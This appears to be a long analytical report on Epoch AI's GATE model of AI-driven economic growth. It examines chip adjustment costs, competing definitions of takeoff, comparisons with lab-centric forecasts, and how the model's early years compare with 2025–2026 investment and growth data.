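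The overnight rise in labour that begins this story cannot happen in GATE. The supply of digital workers depends on the stock of chips, the quality of software and the size of the largest training run, all of which change gradually in the model.

The planner can, however, move compute freely between training and running digital workers at any time. If training still used half of all effective compute when it ended, switching that half to digital workers would double their number and raise output by up to 57%. Even this shift is likely to be gradual, because the benefit of extra training shrinks before it disappears.

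### The price of buying chips quickly

Adjustment costs make chips more expensive the faster the planner expands the stock. From the formula in the *GATE* paper, the average price, as a multiple of the price without adjustment costs, is

((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × x)

Here x is the computing capacity bought in a year as a share of the existing stock. The timescale a is 2 years by default, and the exponent χ is 4. Users can set the timescale anywhere from 1 to 4 years and the exponent from 3 to 5, with very different results:

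| Capacity bought in a year, as a share of the stock | Default | Mildest settings | Most severe settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 times the price | 1.3 | 8.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 2.3 | 156 |
| 900%, a tenfold rise | 1,800 | 37 | 385,000 |

These are purchases before depreciation. Since chips lose 30% of their capacity a year, buying 30% only keeps the stock constant. To end the year with twice as much capacity, the planner has to buy 130% of the stock, at 16 times the price.

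At Epoch's default price, all the compute available for running AI at the start of 2025 would have cost about $10 billion. Spending a tenth of world output would have bought 1,100 times as much if there were no adjustment costs. With adjustment costs, the same spending would have made the stock only about five times larger, and spending all of world output would have made it less than nine times larger.

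Without this brake, GATE would come close to a jump. Suppose AI could already do every task at its minimum running compute, and the planner spent half of a year's output on chips at 2025 prices. The chips would supply 11 billion units of effective labour, about three times the human workforce, and output would rise around 2.5-fold. If effective compute cost a tenth as much, output would rise almost tenfold.

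Adjustment costs also lower growth in the long run. The estimate of 43% a year after full automation, worked out earlier from GATE's formulas, left them out. On a steady path, chips, machines and output all grow at the same rate g, so the planner buys chips equal to g + 0.3 of the stock each year. For this to be worthwhile at the default settings, an extra dollar's worth of chips has to add this much output a year:

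(r − g) × (1 + 2x)^3 + ((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / 8

where r is the return that the planner requires. The cube is the cost of the last chip bought, which is higher than the average cost. The second term is the yearly spending needed to keep each dollar's worth of chips growing at the rate g. A similar condition holds for machines and buildings. Combining the two with the production function gives these growth rates, which are continuously compounded and assume that technology has stopped improving:

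| Price of effective compute | No adjustment costs | Mildest settings for chips | Default | Most severe settings for chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 price | 43% | 22% | 9% | No growth |
| A tenth of it | 260% | 89% | 44% | 14% |
| A hundredth of it | 1,200% | 220% | 100% | 40% |

With default adjustment costs, growth after full automation reaches 30% only if effective compute is about five times cheaper than in 2025. Full automation alone therefore does not guarantee explosive growth in the model. The compute requirement is modest, though, because GATE's chips and software would meet it in about two years at their initial rate of improvement.

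### Machines and buildings

Ordinary capital limits growth mainly because the stock is too large to expand quickly. GATE starts with $450 trillion of machines, equipment and buildings, about four times yearly output. If the world had spent all its 2025 output on ordinary capital, the stock would have grown by about 15% and output by only 5%.

The adjustment costs here are much milder than for chips. Adding an amount I to a stock of K costs

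I + a × I² / (2K)

with a timescale a of one year. Removing these costs from the example would raise the growth of the stock from 15% to only 18%. Output, which has to pay for all new capital, would still be small compared with the existing stock.

Epoch AI overstates these costs in its documentation. It says they absorb about 70% of the money when the planner spends 100% of the value of the stock in a year. By the formula, they absorb 27% and the other 73% becomes new capital, so Epoch may have confused the share lost with the share kept. Even at the longest timescale users can choose, two years, the loss is only 38%.

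The default timescale may be too short. Epoch chose one year, the bottom of the one-to-three-year range it cites from British data for 1970 to 2000. Golub asked why the capital costs take the form they do, which the draft didn't explain, and described the paper's assumptions about adjustment costs in general as controversial.

### Gradual gains in ability

The automation curve is the third factor that prevents an instant jump. Between the start of the rise and full automation, each extra 10% of tasks takes about 4.6 times as much training compute, including the last 10%. This multiple is between 3 and 9 across Epoch's plausible range for the FLOP gap.

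Compute can rise gradually and still automate tasks quickly. If training runs kept growing fivefold and software kept improving by 70% each year, AI would go from performing 10% of tasks to all of them in a little over six years, with the last tenth taking less than nine months. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, treat rapid automation as a driver of explosive growth separate from the growth of the AI workforce.

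Suppose AI gained all its missing abilities at once when the training run reached 10^34 eFLOP, and the world then had 10^34 eFLOP a year for running AI. Each newly automated task would need the full 100,000 times its minimum running compute. AI would be worth using for only about 55% of tasks, and people would move to the rest. Output would rise to about 2.5 times its previous level.

This would still be a jump, but a much smaller one than in the thought experiment, because the amount of running compute limits it. With unlimited compute, the same cliff would produce an unlimited jump. The shape of the curve therefore matters less than how fast the world can build chips.

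### The planner's patience

The planner's risk aversion, η, gives it a reason to spread consumption over time. If it instead invested all output, growth after full automation at 2025 compute prices would be about 18% a year rather than 9% with adjustment costs, and 68% rather than 43% without them.

Consumption preferences can therefore determine whether growth passes the 30% threshold, but they do little to explain why growth doesn't jump instantly. Even a planner that consumed nothing could invest only one year's output each year.

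### Derived and assumed

The absence of an instant jump in chips or machines follows from the model's equations. The planner pays for both out of current output, and the price of chips rises steeply if it buys many at once.

By contrast, GATE assumes smooth software progress by using a research formula that excludes sudden breakthroughs. Software has no adjustment costs, so a breakthrough that made algorithms ten times more efficient overnight would multiply the digital workforce by ten. If digital workers already supplied nearly all labour, output would rise 4.5-fold at once.

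The exponent of 4 is also a judgement. Epoch uses an exponent of 2 for ordinary capital, following standard practice, and argues that the chip supply chain must be harder to expand because it relies on specialised machines, chemicals and packaging. Epoch has better evidence for the two-year timescale. John VerWey's 2021 study of 635 chip factories found that they took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. But the time needed to build one factory doesn't show how much more it would cost to build twenty at once, which is what the exponent is supposed to measure.

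The simulation's yearly time steps could also make growth look smoother than it would be. Chips bought in one step add to the stock available in the next, so the extra output from new chips can be reinvested in more chips only about once a year. Epoch found that other time steps gave similar answers as long as they were short enough. That is reassuring for growth of 30% a year but not for much faster change. If AI research sped up as much as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calculates, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks, so one GATE step would cover roughly ten years' worth.

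The program also divides the range of tasks into 20 points when it assigns digital workers, so in practice the automation curve moves in steps of about 5% of tasks. Small, sudden rises in the simulated curves may come from this grid and have no economic meaning.

### Reasons to think the brakes are too strong

Recent growth in computing power is hard to reconcile with GATE's default costs. AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. With depreciation of 30%, the industry would have had to add 190% of the existing stock. In GATE, adding that much costs 35 times what it would without adjustment costs. An H100, which Epoch prices at $40,000, would therefore cost $1.4 million, whereas AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to the same page.

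Part of the problem is the starting price of $40,000, which Epoch took from a 2023 news report about H100s on eBay. The chips were scarce then, so the price probably already included a scarcity premium, and GATE adds another.

The formula also treats better chips as if they were more chips. If chips improved by 27.5% a year and capacity grew only for that reason, the planner would pay 4.4 times what it would pay without adjustment costs, even though factories might be making no more chips. Better designs can expand capacity without new factories. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the number of chips rose by only about 65%. Broadcom is one supplier and may have taken factory capacity from others, so this does not show that the whole industry could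 expand as fast.

Greenblatt raised a further objection, asking whether AI could substantially speed up the building of chip factories. It might automate construction or, once far more capable than people, replace the existing supply chain altogether. GATE's exponent stays the same throughout the simulation, so even at full automation, when AI can in theory do all the work of building a factory, doubling the stock of chips is as hard in percentage terms as it was in 2025. Some delays would remain because production steps take a certain time whoever performs them, but a shortage of skilled builders should no longer cause any.

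### Reasons to think they are too weak

In GATE, the planner pays more to expand faster but never has to wait for construction. A tenfold expansion in one year is extremely expensive, but a rich enough economy can afford it. Real chip factories take about two years to build, and no amount of money could cut that to a month. A model with construction delays would rule out the fastest expansions.

The *GATE* paper acknowledges that shortages of energy, electricity and chip-making capacity could limit computing in ways that its cost formula misses. The model also lets digital workers start physical work without waiting for robots. Potlogea and Ho report two other objections from sceptics, that companies adopt new technology slowly and that a few powerful AI firms might expand the digital workforce less than a competitive market would.

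Investors may also lose confidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest training runs cost about $500 million in computing and that the next generation will cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Companies might cut this spending sharply if revenue disappointed them, which would slow the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. GATE's default planner knows that full automation is coming, so a few years of poor returns would not make it invest less.

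These objections apply at different speeds of growth. The evidence from 2026 suggests that GATE overstates the cost of doubling or tripling the chip stock in a year, which the industry has already done. Construction delays matter more for expansions of tenfold or more, which nobody has attempted from today's base. Realistic costs would therefore probably be lower than GATE's for moderate expansion and prohibitive for extreme expansion. Explosive growth would then be easier to reach than the default settings imply, provided robots and electricity kept up, but a jump driven by new chips would be even less likely.

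## How takeoff is defined in GATE and in models of an AI lab

"Takeoff" is the usual word for the period in which AI goes from having limited effects to transforming the world, but forecasters disagree about when it starts and ends. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* measured it from human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, while several recent models start the period earlier. Lab-centric models also measure the speed of research inside an AI company, whereas GATE measures the growth of the world economy.

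### Two measures in one simulation

GATE has no variable or single date for takeoff. Its users can instead track the share of tasks that AI can do and the yearly growth of GWP. Takeoff might then run from when the share of tasks begins to rise until full automation, or from 5% GWP growth to 30%, the threshold for explosive growth.

The two measures can give different results. In the default run, growth passes 30% when AI can do 50 to 70% of tasks, so by the growth measure takeoff would be over before AI could do the remaining 30 to 50%. AI could also do every task without growth becoming explosive. If effective compute were no cheaper than in 2025, the default adjustment costs would hold growth after full automation to about 9% a year.

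GWP growth depends on saving, chip supply and the stock of machines, as well as on what AI can do. Neither curve shows how fast AI research is progressing.

### From a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a source of GATE's FLOP gap, measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. Davidson weights the tasks by their economic value in 2020. He counts any work as cognitive if a person could do it remotely or if the brain does it, so the definition includes part of a plumber's job.

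"Readily" means organisations would profit from reorganising their work around the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. The world must also have enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does the task. GATE's share of tasks is defined more loosely, because it ignores the cost of running AI and the time companies need to adopt it.

Davidson admits that starting at 20% is fairly arbitrary. AI might reach 5% through a single success such as self-driving cars, whereas at 50% it might already be transforming the world. At 20% it could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, a fifth of what the world pays for labour. He also considered measuring takeoff by economic growth, for example as a rise from 5% to 30% a year, but objected that AI's abilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks delayed the effect on output.

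The length of takeoff is roughly a distance divided by a speed. The distance is the increase in training compute needed to go from AI that can automate 20% of tasks to AI that can automate 100%. Davidson's best guess for this increase is four orders of magnitude, but he considers anything from one to eight plausible. On GATE's default curve it is 5.3 orders of magnitude, although GATE's tasks include manual work.

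Davidson then estimated the speed in stages:

| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate of human investment, without AI automation | 8 years |
| Fuller simulation of human investment, with more bottlenecks | 12 years |
| The same simulation, with AI automating research and the wider economy | 5 years |
| Median of many simulations with randomly varied parameters | 3 years |

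Automation more than halves the time in the third row. As AI takes over tasks in software and hardware research, software and hardware improve faster, which lets AI take over more tasks. The median in the last row is lower partly because in some of those simulations AI research is easier to automate than other work.

The median simulated takeoff lasted three years. A tenth of the simulations took less than 0.8 years, and another tenth took more than 12.5. Davidson's own median estimate was also three years, but he gave a 10% chance that takeoff would last more than 20 years.

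He separately estimated the interval Bostrom had in mind. He expected superintelligence less than a year after AI could do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. His main reason was that such AI would raise the effort going into software research more than tenfold, when software was already doubling in efficiency about once a year.

### Milestones inside an AI company

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon build superintelligence. Its forecasts follow the leading AI company through a series of milestones. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines the main ones as follows:

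| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Can do all of the company's coding and replace its programmers |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Can do all of the company's AI research, with judgement equal to the best human researcher's |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the company's best researcher by twice the gap between its best and median researchers |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | At least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
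| Artificial superintelligence | Exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The project usually measures takeoff as the number of years between the automated coder and artificial superintelligence. It also tracks "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the company's software research.

After AI has taken over the coding, uplift depends mainly on research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and at selecting and interpreting experiments. Faster coding helps less and less because the company has a limited number of chips for running experiments. With better taste, the company learns more from each experiment, and the AI it builds as a result may have even better taste. This loop accelerates if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

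With forecaster Eli Lifland's median parameters, taste alone does not make progress accelerate. Each doubling of uplift takes 20% longer than the one before, but in 38% of simulations the doublings get shorter. The model also includes growth in the company's computing power, so takeoff can continue even when taste alone is not enough.

Lifland's version of the model gives a 26% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year and a 43% chance that it lasts less than three. His own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the general economy. GATE covers the economy and chip production but leaves out the automation of research.

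The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median date for the first milestone, an automated coder, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In July 2026, Kokotajlo told the *80,000 Hours Podcast* that full automation of AI research would probably come by the end of 2028 (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Rodriguez and Cox's summary calls that event "AI takeoff", so "takeoff" can refer to a moment as well as a period.

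A later 2026 update from the AI Futures Project made the modelled takeoff somewhat slower. In the earlier version, the company benefited from better algorithms immediately, but in practice it must first train a new model with them. The project also clarified that its forecasts assume AI companies go as fast as they technically can, so they don't apply if governments intervene. In the project's *AI 2040*, a scenario written as a recommendation, the United States and China intervene to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

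### Years of progress squeezed into one

*Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, classifies fast progress by what AI improves. In a software explosion, AI improves only software. The second type adds better chip technology, and the third, a "full-stack" explosion, also adds greater chip production. GATE most closely resembles the full-stack type, since its output pays for chips that raise output further. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue that a software explosion would probably concentrate power in one company or country, while a full-stack explosion would spread it across many countries and industries.

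Davidson and Houlden estimated the size of the software version in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). They start from the moment when AI can do all AI research and ask how much progress would fit into a year, with no fixed end point. They measure progress in years at the recent rate of AI progress, which includes gains from both software and computing power, but they count only gains from new software. They give about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

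Davidson and Houlden describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers. They use an estimate by Greenblatt to illustrate what a million-fold gain might mean. A company that began with 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top expert and thinking 30 times as fast as a person, could end with 30 million superintelligent ones thinking 120 times as fast. By default, GATE limits software progress to a 10,000-fold improvement, which would rule out a million-fold gain.

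These forecasts cover different intervals, so comparing them doesn't show which group expects the fastest takeoff. Davidson's median of three years is for an interval that ends when AI can replace all human cognitive work. The AI Futures Project's interval begins with a system that may be able to replace only programmers, and it continues to superintelligence. The same future could have a three-year takeoff by one definition and a one-year takeoff by the other.

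### Money instead of researchers

In Davidson's model, AI takes over research tasks directly, whereas in GATE it speeds up research only by raising world output, which gives the planner more to spend. The *GATE* paper uses total research spending as the input and does not track whether people or AI systems do the work. The AI Futures Project describes both models as modelling how AI speeds up AI research, which is right for Davidson's but not for GATE.

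Extra spending also has little effect. In GATE's efficiency law, the pace of software progress is proportional to research spending raised to the power λ, which is 0.14 by default. To make progress ten times as fast, the planner must therefore multiply spending by

10^(1/0.14) ≈ 14 million

Epoch puts software research spending at $5 billion a year at the start of 2025. Fourteen million times that is about $70 quadrillion, more than 600 times gross world product in 2025. If the world had spent its entire output on software research, progress would have been only about four times as fast.

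Even these figures apply only at the very start of the speedup, because the spending needed to keep the same pace rises almost fivefold each time efficiency doubles.

Much of this steepness comes from Epoch's adjustment for rising pay, which cut λ from 0.4 to 0.14. Progress ten times as fast would require 316 times as much research labour, but 14 million times as much spending after the adjustment.

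The direction of that adjustment is reasonable for human researchers. Epoch's $5 billion corresponds to 50,000 researchers earning $100,000 each, and no company could hire 316 times as many, or 16 million, without an enormous rise in pay. But a company can copy AI researchers and pay only for the computing power. If research labour kept its 2025 price however much of it a company used, 316 times as much would cost $1.6 trillion a year, or about 1.4% of GWP. Experiments would add to the cost, but the world could at least afford that sum.

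Erdil and colleagues regard spending as a flexible way to measure research effort, because users can choose a low λ for research that depends on people and a higher one for automated research. But λ stays fixed throughout a simulation, so GATE cannot represent research that starts out dependent on scarce people and becomes easier to buy as AI learns to do it. That change drives the lab-centric models.

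Potlogea and Ho conclude that a software intelligence explosion as people usually imagine it, in which AI improves very rapidly while economic growth changes little, is not possible in GATE. GATE's equations allow software to improve by several orders of magnitude in a year, but they say this would require the whole economy to grow at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000% a year.

How strictly this holds depends on λ. Epoch's plausible range for λ extends to 1, at which ten times the spending makes software improve ten times as fast. At that value, if software still started out improving by 70% a year, spending $500 billion would make it roughly a thousand times better within a year. Since $500 billion is less than half a percent of GWP, the economy would not have to grow first. Output would normally surge soon afterwards, however, because GATE applies better algorithms to every chip in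 the world at once.

GATE's forecast is not especially late, even though the model lacks the research loop. The AI Futures Project reports that GATE with its median parameters predicts artificial general intelligence in 2034. Davidson's model originally predicted it around 2040, but with newer data on computing power and algorithms it predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### One imaginary year in four models

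Suppose an AI company automates all of its research at the start of a year and then improves its software ten times as fast as before, without getting any additional chips. AI can do 20% of tasks in January, and by December the company has trained a new model with its improved algorithms. The company keeps the model to itself, and the world economy grows by 4%.

If software had been improving by 70% a year, the company would make ten years' progress in one. Its algorithms would become 1.7^10, or about 200, times as efficient, a gain of 2.3 orders of magnitude. Each model's measure can then be worked out, assuming that Davidson's tasks are spread evenly across his FLOP gap:

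| Model | Quantity | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|
| GATE | Growth of GWP | 4%, far below explosive growth |
| GATE | Share of all tasks AI can do | From 20% to 55% |
| Davidson (2023) | Share of cognitive tasks AI could readily automate | From 20% to about 66%, if there is enough compute to run it |
| AI Futures Project | Uplift and milestones | Uplift of 10, with the superhuman AI researcher reached |
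| Forethought | Years of total AI progress achieved through software | About 2.5 to 5 |

An economist looking only at GWP would see a slightly better year than usual, while the AI Futures Project would count the same year as part of a takeoff. Davidson would say that takeoff was more than half complete, measured by the distance covered in training compute.

The last row gives a range because the result depends on how much progress counts as a normal year. Training compute has recently grown about fivefold a year, which together with a 70% annual improvement in software makes a normal year's progress 0.93 orders of magnitude. The company's 2.3 orders of magnitude then equal about two and a half normal years, just short of Davidson and Houlden's three-year mark. If software had instead supplied half of recent progress, the same speedup would count as five years. In both cases, a tenfold increase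 in the speed of software research produces less than ten years of AI progress in one year.

GATE could not produce a year like this at its default settings. The research bill would be impossible, and the model has only one level of software efficiency for the whole world, so no company could keep a 200-fold improvement to itself. With enough digital workers, an increase in automation from 20% to 55% would multiply output by up to 2.6, even without new machines, so growth of 4% would be hard to explain.

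A real AI company might well hold back its best system, and its customers might take years to reorganise their work. The *GATE* paper acknowledges that its social planner cannot represent an AI company's decision to delay or speed up the release of new abilities. GWP is therefore a poor early warning of a takeoff that starts inside a company. However, governments publish output figures regularly, while outsiders have to rely on the company's own reports to learn how fast its research is going.

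Lab-centric forecasters do not expect growth to stay at 4% for long. In the *AI 2040* scenario, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, growth is about 85% a year by 2032–33, even though governments hold AI at the level of top human experts. Both GATE and the lab-centric models include explosive growth, but in the lab-centric models research can accelerate well before it.

### Which work AI takes over first

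Some of Epoch's researchers expect most of AI's economic value to come from automating human work across the economy. Potlogea and Ho put the world's total pay for labour at about $50 trillion a year and argue that AI would capture much of it under full automation. Epoch estimates that all AI software researchers together earn one ten-thousandth of that $50 trillion. A company that automated only its own researchers would save little on wages, so the prospect of selling AI to everyone else has to justify most of the spending on chips.

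But wages understate the value of research. Epoch assumes that the world spent $200 billion on AI computing hardware and $5 billion on software research in a year. If algorithms improve by 70%, the new chips can do the work of 1.7 times as many, and the extra chips would have cost $140 billion. By this estimate, a year of research is worth 28 times its cost, so AI companies have a strong reason to automate research early, even though the market for replacing researchers is tiny.

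AI research may also be easier to automate than most work, as Davidson assumed in the Open Philanthropy report. Kokotajlo points out that today's AI systems need far more data than people do to learn a skill, but thinks this matters less in AI research, where companies can generate huge amounts of data. Rodriguez and Cox quote his complaint on the *80,000 Hours Podcast* that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, when it would be much better for the world if they left them until last.

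The evidence from 2026 supports him on programming. According to the AI Futures Project, a group of Anthropic employees who made heavy use of the company's coding tool put the typical speedup from AI at 1.25 times in September 2025. In an April 2026 survey, employees put it at four times. The surveys are not directly comparable, because the first covered only 30 of the heaviest users. People may also overestimate how much AI helps them. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measured a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but believed this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

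Kokotajlo estimated from this evidence that the speedup is two. To forecast the automated coder, he assumes that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months and that the milestone corresponds to a speedup of 20. The gain then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months and puts the milestone in roughly the spring of 2028. If he started from METR's lowest figure instead, the rise would take 44 months and the milestone would come in early 2030. Because the growth is exponential, a very large disagreement about the present speedup moves the date by only two years, and the assumption that the doublings will continue matters more.

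There is less evidence about research taste, the other skill that the AI Futures Project considers essential. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, matched expert humans in research taste, but only on tasks with checkable answers. Much of a researcher's judgement concerns questions whose answers nobody can check until an expensive experiment has finished.

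Broad automation and research automation are both already under way, and each supports the other, though research automation may be further along. The AI Futures Project notes that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years. That money comes from customers who use AI for their own work, including programming, and it helps pay for the chips that the company uses in research.

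The more important disagreement is over how much faster AI improves when its researchers improve. A fourfold speedup in coding does not make research four times as fast if the staff then spend their time waiting for experiments. In that case the company needs more chips, so it depends on revenue and chip factories much as GATE's planner does. Lifland's median parameters partly support this view, since better research taste alone does not keep progress accelerating. But in more than a third of his simulations it does, and a company in that position could move far ahead of the economy without waiting for more revenue or chip factories.

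Researchers cannot distinguish these cases by surveying programmers. A better test would compare how quickly a company's algorithms improve before and after it automates much of its research, with the computing power available for experiments held constant.

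## How the simulated path compares with 2025 and 2026

GATE's simulation starts in January 2025, so we can compare its first years with real ones, even though we can't yet check its picture of the world after full automation. In the default run, the planner invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, which is at least 25 times actual investment. World output grows by 23% in 2027, while official forecasts put growth that year below 4%.

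### AI investment

Potlogea and Ho published the figure of $25 trillion, or 24% of GWP, in June 2025. Three months earlier, the *GATE* launch post gave 20% of world output, "nearly $20T/year", and called the prediction unrealistic. The same post said investment in the world's computing supply might exceed 10% of output, about 50 times the level at the time. Epoch has not explained the difference between 20% and 24%, but it is far smaller than the gap between either figure and the actual level.

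Epoch AI estimates that major AI firms spent about $50 billion a quarter in 2024, or $200 billion for the year, which was 0.2% of GWP. In the first quarter of 2026, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4% of US GDP, up from 0.7%, according to a June 2026 entry on Epoch AI's page about the economics of AI. With US GDP at roughly $31 trillion, this is about $430 billion a year. Even if the rest of the world had spent the same amount, the total would have been under $900 billion.

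The gap is much smaller in chips than in dollars, because GATE's adjustment costs make rapid expansion expensive. If all $25 trillion went on chips, then under GATE's default formula, the planner would pay about 460 times the normal price on average and end the year with six times as much computing power. Spending $200 billion would roughly double computing power, so 125 times as much money buys only about four times as many chips. The world's actual AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, which is slower than the simulated sixfold rise but not drastically slower.

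### World growth

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027 (后, 2026, *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*, on the Chinese business site Yicai). These rates exclude inflation (Nordqvist, 2026, *IMF forecasts 3.1% growth with less room to absorb another shock*), so they are comparable with GATE's. To match GATE's default run, growth in 2027 would have to be nearly seven times the IMF's forecast.

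According to the Yicai report, the IMF sees AI's effect on growth so far as a boost to demand, as companies order chips and build data centres, which helps exporters such as South Korea. The IMF is unsure whether AI will also raise productivity enough to expand supply. In GATE, by contrast, nearly all the extra growth comes from supply, through the work of digital workers.

Official statistics may miss some of the effect. An August 2026 report on Epoch AI's page estimates that they understate US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they leave out most of the income Nvidia generates in the United States. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the correction would add less than 0.1 percentage points to world growth.

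The supply of chips is another check on the 23%. In October 2026 Epoch's Jason Li estimated that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models. An agent can work around the clock, about four times the hours of a full-time employee, so this is equivalent to about 140 to 720 million workers, or 4% to 20% of the human workforce. If the agents could do any job as well as a person, GATE's production function implies that they would raise output once, by 2.5% to 13%, with today's machines and buildings. Li also found that the same chips could run billions of agents on efficient open models. Those models are not currently good enough to replace people, but if they were, chip supply would not be the limit.

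AI costs have fallen faster in the real world than in the model. Epoch's Luke Emberson and David Roodman found that the cost of a given level of AI performance on five benchmarks had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. In GATE, improvements in chips and algorithms initially make effective compute only 2.2 times cheaper each year. Epoch chose a cautious rate for algorithms because it expects progress on narrow benchmarks to outpace progress towards automating every task. Even so, slow technical progress is unlikely to explain the shortfall in investment and growth.

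### Why investors spend less than the planner

The planner buys chips until the last one costs as much as it is worth. Under the default formula, the last chip costs 45 times the normal price when spending is $200 billion, about 140 times at $900 billion, and about 1,700 times at $25 trillion. A factor can therefore explain the whole gap in spending only if it lowers the expected value of a chip by more than nine tenths.

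Potlogea and Ho first switched on the research wedge, the add-on for research spillovers between companies. Investment in 2025 barely changed. The wedge leaves the value of existing chips alone, and it may also be weaker than it sounds. Epoch describes a wedge of 10 as making the planner underestimate the returns to research tenfold. In the formula, however, it is research spending that the wedge divides by 10, and software and hardware progress respond so weakly to spending that the perceived return falls by only about 28%. (The equation that Epoch printed also omits one division by the wedge. Taken literally, it would make research about seven times more attractive.)

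Investor uncertainty has a larger effect. With the wedge still in place, Potlogea and Ho gave the planner a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks, and initial investment fell from 24% of GWP to about 15%. By the chip formula, this means the planner will pay about 30% less for the last chip. That is a modest response to a 50% chance of failure, but even automation that stopped at 30% would be very valuable, since going from 10% to 30% could raise GATE's output by as much as half, or some $55 trillion a year. Investment would probably fall to actual levels only if the planner doubted that AI could do much more than it already does.

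In a review for Epoch, Golub points out that, apart from research spillovers, markets would choose the same plan as the planner if they were sufficiently complete, meaning that people could trade and insure against everything relevant. Spillovers explain almost none of the gap in the simulation. That leaves three possible explanations for the rest: real markets are far from complete, investors' beliefs differ from the planner's, or the model is wrong.

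Potlogea and Ho list possible reasons of all three kinds. Investors may expect regulators to block the use of AI, or governments to tax away unusually high profits. They may worry about the cost of robots for physical work. They may dislike odds they cannot estimate, assume that the future will resemble the past, or follow the crowd. GATE may also be misspecified in ways that investors can see. No one has simulated any of these. A tax would have to take more than 90% of the returns to close the gap on its own, and few investors can be expecting a tax that high. The cost of robots looks like a more promising explanation, because GATE lets AI do manual work without robots.

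Potlogea and Ho admit that they cannot identify the main cause of the gap. They still treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against the harm AI might do. This inference is weak, because a gap of this size could equally be evidence against the model, and the simulation gives no way to tell how much of it comes from underinvestment and how much from flaws in the model.

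### What outside readers made of the model

Golub was the most favourable reviewer. He expected GATE's treatment of technology to become a benchmark for economists and singled out how it separates hardware from software progress, which he had not seen in earlier work. He recommended publication and thought a leading economics journal might accept the paper.

Golub's main worry was that the substitution parameter ρ stays fixed while the relationship between people and AI changes. An AI system that handles routine work today makes an experienced employee more valuable, but a later one might supervise or replace that employee. He thought a changing ρ could overturn many of the model's qualitative predictions. He also asked Epoch to add investment taxes and subsidies. He doubted that companies necessarily do too little AI research, since they also ignore the risks they impose on others. The published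 *GATE* paper cites the work by Ide and Talamàs that Golub recommended, but Epoch kept ρ fixed.

Greenblatt, who spent about three hours on the paper, thought the model was too slow. In *Comments from Ryan*, he credited Epoch with a better account than its predecessors gave of how AI earns money and how that money pays for chip factories. But he called its assumptions about research and superhuman ability "fatal". When he ran the 95th-percentile preset, it produced a much less aggressive takeoff than his own median forecast, and he could not find settings that reproduced his view. He also noted that the model has no separate category for the computing power companies use in experiments, which he believed was more than they use for either training or useful work.

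In their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (Benzell and Fradkin, 2025), the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin took the opposite view on growth. Both put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at around one in a thousand, and reading the paper hardly changed their estimates. Benzell reasoned that even if AI that could do all remote work arrived the next day, it would cover perhaps a quarter of jobs, and two years would be too short to rebuild everything else. Average growth of 23% also requires enormous gains in work such as mining ore by hand.

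They then tried to slow growth in the model. With the highest compute requirement that the playground allows, growth still reached 10% by 2030. Lowering the FLOP gap fraction from 55% to 40% delayed the surge by only a year. Benzell objected that a useful model should at least allow for a future without a takeoff.

Benzell's strongest criticism is about saving. In GATE, one planner decides how much the world invests, but automation on this scale would move income from workers to the owners of capital, who may save more or less than workers do. Governments also affect saving when they run deficits. Benzell had urged Tamay Besiroglu, one of GATE's developers, to let users set the saving rate, and Epoch's list of parameters still has no such setting.

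GATE's figures support him. Replacing worn-out machines and buildings takes about $29 trillion a year in the model, or 27% of output, which is roughly what the world saves. To spend another 24% of output on AI, the planner has to cut consumption sharply or let the ordinary capital stock run down, and no real institution could order either change within a year. The launch post confirms that the planner moves substantial resources out of ordinary capital.

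Benzell and Fradkin concluded that GATE was no good for prediction but useful for helping technologists and economists talk to each other, because it puts the technologists' assumptions in terms that economists can dispute. Potlogea and Ho, who don't believe the 23% figure either, were somewhat reassured that critics attack GATE from both sides, but those critics object to different things. Benzell and Fradkin doubt that output can respond so quickly, while Greenblatt expects AI itself to advance faster. Both could be right, in which case GATE overstates growth in the 2020s and understates AI progress.

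### GATE among other growth forecasts
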